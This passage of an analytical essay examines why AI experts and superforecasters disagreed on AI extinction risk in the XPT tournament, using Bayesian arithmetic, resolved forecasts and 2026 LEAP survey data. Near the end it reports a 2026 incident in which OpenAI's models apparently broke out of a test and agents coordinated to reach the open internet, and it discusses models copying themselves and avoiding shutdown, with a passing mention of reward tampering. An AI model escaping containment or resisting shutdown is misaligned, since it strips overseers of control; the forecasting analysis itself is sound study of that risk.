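The explanation is compatible with participants being honest. *The Extinction Tournament* argues that without incentives either way, one has to trust reasonable people with good track records to be smart and honest. A smart, honest participant can still read a long discussion mainly for the comments that agree with them. Molly Hickman, a co-author of the article, writes in *How Not To Predict The Future* that even the best forecasters tend to trust their preconceptions too much.

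### How strong the evidence would have had to be

Bayes' rule, which gives Bayesian agents their name, is simplest in terms of odds, here meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen / chance of seeing it if the event won't)

The fraction in brackets is the strength of the evidence. If a medical test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a positive result has a strength of 8, because it is eight times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy.

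A 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to odds of 0.0038, and a 3% chance to odds of 0.031. To go from the superforecasters' final median to the AI experts', someone would need evidence with a strength of about 8, the same as one positive result on that test. An expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction. If they met halfway, each would change their odds by a factor of about 2.8, and both would arrive at

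√(0.0038 × 0.031) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%

Arguments about 2100 are usually much weaker evidence than a medical test, so evidence with a strength of eight can be hard to find, even in four months and five million words. For example, clever people can describe how an AI system might tamper with its own reward whether or not AI will ever kill anyone. Suppose someone would come up with that argument 90% of the time in a world where AI will cause extinction, and 80% in a world where it won't. Hearing the argument then has a strength of only 90/80, or 1.125, and raises an estimate from 0.38% to 0.43%. A superforecaster would need about 18 independent arguments of this strength to reach 3%.

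Bayes' rule also implies that when two people see the same evidence and agree on its strength, the ratio between their odds stays the same, because both multiply their odds by the same number. Suppose reassuring news about AI safety had halved everyone's odds during the tournament. The experts' median would have fallen from its initial 6% to 3.1%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would have shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8 without either group persuading the other.

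The final medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. If each median is treated as one person's belief, the experts moved about as much as this imaginary news would have moved them, and the superforecasters moved less. So the experts' change is compatible with Bayesian learning, even if they learned nothing from the superforecasters.

### When rational people must agree

The usual argument that rational people should not keep disagreeing comes from a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. It applies to two Bayesians who have a common prior, meaning they would give the same probability if they had the same information. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on indefinitely. Aumann proved that the two estimates must then be equal, even if neither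 person has given the other any reasons.

The intuition behind the proof is that if an expert arrives at 3% and an equally rational superforecaster with the same prior arrives at a lower number, each must conclude that the other has seen evidence they haven't. Each adjusts, hears the other's new estimate, and adjusts again until neither has a reason to move.

An example shows where they might end up. If they started from the same probability and then saw separate, independent evidence, each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's estimate. Together they should arrive at

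shared odds = (superforecaster's odds × expert's odds) / starting odds

Two people who started at 1% and are now at 0.38% and 3% should agree on about 1.2% once they combine their evidence. If they started at 0.1%, both have seen alarming evidence and should agree on about 10.5%, well above either estimate. If they started at 10%, both have seen reassuring evidence and should agree on about 0.1%. The halfway point of 1.1% is right only if they also started there.

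The XPT came closest to meeting the common knowledge condition. By the last stage, participants could read other teams' forecasts as well as their own team's. But the people most worried about AI overestimated what others would forecast, so not everyone had an accurate picture of the other side, let alone common knowledge of it.

Nobody can check directly whether the participants had a common prior, because the experts had already spent years learning about their subjects when they made their private first forecasts. But if the groups had differed only in what they knew, their estimates should have converged as they shared that knowledge. The gap remained after the XPT's debates, and a much larger one remained after the 2023 project. This makes a common prior unlikely, although the groups may not have shared everything they knew, since people can't always put their knowledge into words.

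Aumann's result also depends on each person trusting the other to reason correctly and report honestly. That trust was missing when superforecasters dismissed Toby Ord's estimates as one philosopher's opinion.

Suppose a superforecaster puts limited trust in AI experts' worry, thinking that an expert would be worried 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because worried people choose to work on the subject. An expert's worry is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so learning that one expert is worried raises the superforecaster's estimate from 0.38% to only 0.57%.

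Six experts who reached this opinion independently would raise it to 4.2%, but six who all took it from the same book would count as one. A superforecaster could therefore know that dozens of experts were worried and reasonably change their forecast very little. An expert could discount the superforecasters for the same reason, as Hadshar describes them as a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

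So Bayesians who barely changed their minds would be puzzling only if they also shared a prior and trusted each other. Bayesians who disagreed about how new technologies usually turn out, or about whose judgment to trust, could have behaved much as the XPT's participants did. The organizers needed evidence beyond the lack of agreement to show that participants were searching for confirmation.

### What the most worried participants got wrong

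Karger and colleagues found that the participants who most strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a pattern like the first. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts were far apart on hardly any short-run questions. On questions that would resolve somewhat later, the differences between experts and superforecasters were still moderate. For example, the experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

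This is the pattern to expect if people exaggerate when nobody can catch them. A forecaster who claimed that AI would transform the economy by 2024 would soon have looked foolish, but giving AI a high chance of killing everyone by 2100 carries no such risk.

But honest people who think the danger will come late should produce the same pattern. Karger compared the two sides to people trying to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. Suppose two forecasters think the annual risk of extinction from AI was 0.001% in 2023. One expects it to stay constant, and the other expects it to double every eight years. Their cumulative estimates are 0.008% and 0.011% by the end of 2030, which are almost impossible to tell apart, but 0.08% and about 9% by the end of 2100. The second forecaster's estimate is extreme only at long range, and neither forecaster has searched for confirmation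 or worried about embarrassment.

Other long-range questions suggest that a long wait for the result is not enough to make people disagree. No participant will be embarrassed by the result on extinction from asteroids or other natural causes by 2100 either, yet the two groups gave nearly identical medians. The organizers' explanation can account for this, because the rate of asteroid impacts is known, which leaves little room to choose evidence that suits one's view. But the explanation then depends on ambiguity as well as the long wait. The XPT cannot easily separate the two, since the AI questions with the most distant answers were also the hardest to interpret.

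The second finding, that worried participants overestimated others' forecasts, fits more directly with the idea that people look for confirmation of their views. Someone who mostly reads and remembers people who agree with them will overestimate how common their views are, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

Yet even an unbiased forecaster could make this mistake. In the 2021 model of reciprocal scoring by Karger and colleagues, people expect others' answers to match their own best guess, so anyone who happens to make a high estimate will overestimate other people's. This explains the mistake well before the debate, but poorly after forecasters had spent months reading each other's forecasts.

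The overestimates are also a problem for the part of the explanation about embarrassment. Participants could earn money by predicting other people's forecasts, so anyone who overestimated the superforecasters' median stood to lose some of it within months. If this was wishful thinking, it occurred even though the result would be known soon. The finding is therefore some evidence that people favored their own side's view, but not that they did so because nobody would soon prove them wrong.

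### The people who best predicted everyone else

The link between predicting others well and giving low estimates of risk held among both experts and superforecasters. Hadshar reports medians for the best fifth of each group:

| Median estimate | Best fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | All superforecasters | Best fifth of AI experts (5 people) | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
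| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |

For extinction by 2100, the five experts' median is lower than the median of all superforecasters. It is 2.7 times the median of the 16 best superforecasters, whereas the medians of the full groups differ by a factor of about eight. If skill at predicting opinions is a sign of good judgment in general, these figures suggest that the typical expert's 3% was too high. Hadshar says that readers would then have a reason to give the lower estimates more weight, but that there isn't yet enough evidence that the link holds for long-range forecasts.

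The median of five experts is the third-highest answer. If seven of the 29 AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24% or less, five experts picked at random would have a median that low about 7% of the time, even if skill at predicting opinions had nothing to do with beliefs about risk. The agreement also doesn't extend to extinction by 2050, where the best experts' median is 40 times the best superforecasters', slightly more than the ratio of 37 between the full groups.

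The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that people who have been talking to each other about forecasting for years can know each other's habits without having better judgment about AI.

The scoring method may also have favored people with low estimates. If the XPT penalized squared errors, as the 2021 paper did, two participants who each assumed that everyone shared their view could get very different scores. One who put the risk of extinction at 20% would miss the experts' median by 17 percentage points and the superforecasters' by almost 20. One who put it at 0.0001% would miss them by only 3 points and 0.4 points. The second person would score better without understanding others any better, because an estimate can't be more than 3 points below a median of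 3%. Measuring errors as ratios would have penalized the second person much more heavily.

Predicting opinion is a different task from predicting events. A forecaster can know that the experts will say 3% without knowing whether 3% is right. The 2020 COVID-19 teams, for example, agreed closely but still underestimated deaths.

These results bear on Aumann's theorem in one way. Anyone who accurately predicted both groups' estimates knew that the AI experts were much more worried than the superforecasters. If the best 16 superforecasters were among them, they knew the experts' opinion and still gave an estimate about one thirty-fourth as high. Low trust in the experts' judgment would explain that gap, but ignorance of their opinion would not.

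### Whether the explanation also fits the superforecasters

The superforecasters had just as little reason to fear an embarrassing result. They had built their reputations on questions that resolved within months, but the question of AI extinction would not resolve that soon. If people are freer to search for confirmation when a question is distant, that should apply to both sides. A superforecaster who suspected hype could easily have found old predictions about AI that had failed.

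Low estimates may even be the safer choice for someone who worries about looking foolish, so fear of embarrassment can hold estimates down whether or not they are too high. If humanity survives to 2101, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance will look sensible, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to criticize the forecast. The expert who said 3% is also unlikely to be ridiculed, since 3% means that survival was very likely. But an expert whose estimate is 30% might have to explain it to colleagues long before 2101, and could be tempted to give a lower number.

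The article's two findings concern people with high estimates. Equivalent evidence against the superforecasters would show that those with the lowest long-range estimates of AI risk were unremarkable on short-range questions and underestimated how worried other people were. The first part fits what Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, that the most and least worried thirds agreed about the near future. That agreement gives no reason to single out the worried third as the biased one.

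Short-term results don't show which side is biased either. Participants who did better on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried than the others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

There is some evidence that generalists should sometimes give extra weight to specialists' long-range forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage on another slow-moving subject.

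This is only a limited warning to the superforecasters. By 1988 countries had been acquiring nuclear weapons for decades, so specialists had cases to learn from, but no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale considered in the XPT. The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 were also predicting things that rarely change, while the experts who worried about AI were predicting a sharp break with the past.

Karger and colleagues had recognized the lack of feedback in their 2022 proposal, but FRI still expected the debate to produce agreement, so it developed the 2025 explanation after seeing the result. The XPT did not vary the risk of embarrassment while keeping the question the same. The answers to some questions would be known later than others, but those questions also differed in subject and difficulty.

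Researchers could test this directly by asking everyone the same question about AI in 2100 and telling a random half that a panel drawn from both sides would publicly grade their reasoning within a month. If fear of embarrassment keeps people honest with themselves, that half should look at more of the opposing evidence and end up closer to agreement. If people disagree because they have different priors, they might read everything carefully and still keep their original views.

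### Public reviews of the working paper

The Unjournal, which organizes and publishes expert evaluations of research outside the journal system, published two reviews of the XPT's 2023 working paper before the journal article appeared. *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) is dated July 29, and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) is dated August 1. The records identify the reviewers only by number.

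After the article came out, The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude 4.5 to compare it with the earlier version and judge whether the reviews had influenced the changes. Claude concluded that some changes might reflect the reviewers' comments, but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including one to add further statistical measures and inference.

A language model's comparison of two texts is weak evidence of why authors revised a paper. The point about inference, meaning how much of a result could be due to chance, is still relevant. Chance is a serious concern for any conclusion about five experts, and for any comparison that treats teammates who influenced each other as independent. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude might have been wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted, and invited the authors to respond.

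## What happened to the forecasts that have since been resolved

By the middle of 2025, FRI had the answers to 38 of the XPT's shorter-run questions, on which forecasters had risked embarrassment. These questions covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. FRI could now check whether the people who feared AI most, or least, had also been the best at predicting events. FRI says the tournament had 172 questions in total, presumably because it counts each date and version of the original 59 separately.

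### How accurate the participants were

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the average scores higher than about 57% of the others.

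On the resolved questions, the educated members of the public whom FRI had also surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. They did far worse than either the superforecasters or the experts, although their extinction forecasts had fallen between those two groups' medians. So people can give forecasts for 2100 that resemble an expert's even if they lack an expert's skill.

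Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

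Questions about unlikely events also make a tie more likely. If everyone gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, everyone scores well, and the scores don't show who understands nuclear weapons. An overall tie can therefore hide larger differences on particular subjects, as it did on AI.

### The questions about AI

Three of the questions were about benchmarks for language models. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the comprehension of long passages. Models scored much higher on all three than participants had expected. A fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the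 probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

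The experts did better on all four AI questions, but even they gave the actual results an average chance of only about one in four. If the olympiad question were scored as yes-or-no, the superforecasters would have a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.5. Averaged over all 38 questions, the experts' lead of 0.24 on that question is only about 0.006 per question, which helps explain how they could be ahead on AI but only level overall.

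The four results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of large language models contributed to all of them. If they count as a single surprise, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would raise that figure to about 65.

FRI's 2023 report had found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts for three benchmarks. Both findings can be true if the groups gave similar middle forecasts but the experts thought a very high score was more likely. For example, if two people both expect a score of 70, the one who thinks 90 is possible will be less surprised by a 90 than the one who has almost ruled it out.

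### Climate technology fell short

On climate technology, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million tonnes).

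On all of these questions, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so no individual's optimism accounts for both results. But specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they work on. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts are weaker evidence of insight than they seem. Two climate questions are too few to establish such a tendency.

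The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up thought that big changes take a long time. This view did well overall on the 38 questions, since predicting no change beat most individuals. But it did badly on AI benchmarks, and AI was the subject where the skeptics' position most depended on it.

### Accuracy and worry about the long run

FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

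A real but modest link could have escaped notice. A score on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck, and luck blurs any connection between skill and belief. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry about AI is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The correlation in the data would then be about

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

Even with all 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation researchers could distinguish from zero. The scores also combined many subjects, and forecasting hydrogen prices well may have little to do with understanding AI.

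The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk, and Hadshar thought this might be a reason to give those estimates more weight. The resolved forecasts weaken that argument, because the participants who best predicted actual events did not also give lower estimates.

AI experts have earned some extra trust over the superforecasters of 2022 on how fast AI will improve. People who worry about AI can also forecast it well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI as capable as humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the results. But those forecasts covered one year, and someone can predict a benchmark a year ahead without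 having any view of what a much more powerful AI would do to people.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, argues that policymakers should not rely on either side's numbers, because they are not based on a validated model or method. One of its authors advises FRI on its current expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, so the objection is only to forecasts of AI extinction. The accuracy study supports part of this argument, since the one available track record favors neither the high estimates nor the low ones. Governments still have to act on some view of the danger, and a government that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable behaves as if the risk were low.

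The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September, the institute asked four leading models for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Their median was 12.3% by 2100, close to the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. But if people's short-run accuracy is a poor guide to whose long-run estimates to trust, a model's success on short-run questions is not much of a reason to accept the models' median. The models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

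### The gap in 2026

Since 2025 FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Its definition of a catastrophe was close to the XPT's, so the answers can be compared with those from 2022. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by insider.gr, includes the medians for both superforecasters and experts. FRI's own account also includes the experts' medians.

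| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.88% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2.4% | 5% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The gap narrowed from 9.9 to 2.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the experts' median fell.

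LEAP's experts are a different set of people from the XPT's, so their forecasts don't show that the XPT's experts now agree with the superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The XPT's figures for AI came from about 30 AI experts, some of whom FRI found through organizations concerned with existential risk.

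LEAP's experts are also less worried about catastrophes in general. They gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 20% from the XPT's experts of all kinds. A panel of calmer people would give lower figures for both AI and everything else.

Surveys of other experts support this reading. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. With opinion so divided, an organizer can get almost any expert median by changing who is invited. The smaller gap in 2026 is therefore evidence that selection widened the XPT's gap, though a twofold difference remains.

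Other recent figures for "catastrophe" use a much lower threshold than the XPT's, which was about 800 million deaths. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announces a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes on current trends. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

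LEAP's superforecasters were more worried than its experts about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters in 2026 evidently think AI could do harm, but they disagree with the experts about how bad that harm could get.

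The panelists' written reasons also resemble the arguments of 2022 and 2023. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The outcome will show whether governments act, but it will not show which group understands the danger better, because both made the same forecast.

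### Faster progress and the risk of extinction

Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the XPT, their median date for one system passing the four AI tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts predicted when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this agreement would happen before 2100.

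LEAP's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The dates are for a different milestone and come from different people, so only the order of the two groups is worth comparing. They are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, and so leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. If the experts' medians were one person's view, that person's overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 50 / 80 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chances were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this would be in about 2057.

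LEAP also tracks how the same people's forecasts change. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. In the XPT, on a different question, all of the movement had come from the experts.

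Events can change superforecasters' minds about how important AI is and how fast it is progressing. But their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely changed, from 2.13% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026. If that estimate had been low mainly because they underestimated progress, it should have risen much more once they expected faster progress.

Faster AI progress did not have to lead the superforecasters to agree with the AI experts about extinction risk. In the survey after the XPT, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to only 1%, half the AI experts' median without that assumption.

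Bayes' rule gives a similar answer for the benchmark results. If they were 2.5 times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.38% to about 0.94%, less than a third of the experts' 3%. The 2.5 ratio is generous, since models can also get good at mathematics in a world where AI never harms anyone.

The speed of AI progress still affected the forecasts. LEAP asked the experts to imagine slow progress to 2030, which would leave AI as a capable assistant, and rapid progress, which would produce AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. According to insider.gr, the superforecasters'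 estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress.

The superforecasters accept that faster AI progress is more dangerous, and AI has progressed faster than they expected, so their risk estimate should have risen by more than an eighth. Perhaps other news reassured them, or LEAP's superforecasters would have given lower estimates in 2022 than the XPT's did. Or the superforecasters may have updated their timelines without working out what this meant for the risk.

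Their estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the time left had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied risk per year rose about eighteenfold. But people have trouble with probabilities this small, and 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

### The 2023 cruxes on the way to 2030

The follow-up's short-term cruxes run until 2030. The best of them was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In July 2026, after LEAP's survey had closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. OpenAI and METR, the evaluator that the crux refers to by its old name, later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

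Breaking out of a test is one part of the crux, which also requires a finding that models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, so the incident alone would not settle the question.

Both sides could also find support for their views in the reaction to the incident. In 2023 the skeptic James had predicted that a discovery like this would make people work harder on safety. insider.gr reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he was open to slowing down, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower development and independent evaluation. A skeptic can point to this response as the correction they expected, but a concerned participant can answer that it came only after the agents had got out.

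Another crux was whether the XPT superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI would reach 5%. LEAP's figures suggest that superforecasters remain well short of that. LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.4%, and their forecast for extinction should be no higher, because extinction would also be a catastrophe. The crux remains open because they are not the same panel as the XPT's.

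The next large set of XPT questions also comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he has not, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts gave it (99% against 91%). A single question of this kind can therefore provide much stronger evidence against the superforecasters than against the experts.

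The Forecasting Research Institute will then compare forecasters' accuracy with their level of worry again, using forecasts made about eight years ahead. That is a much better test than three years, but the extinction forecasts look seventy years further ahead.
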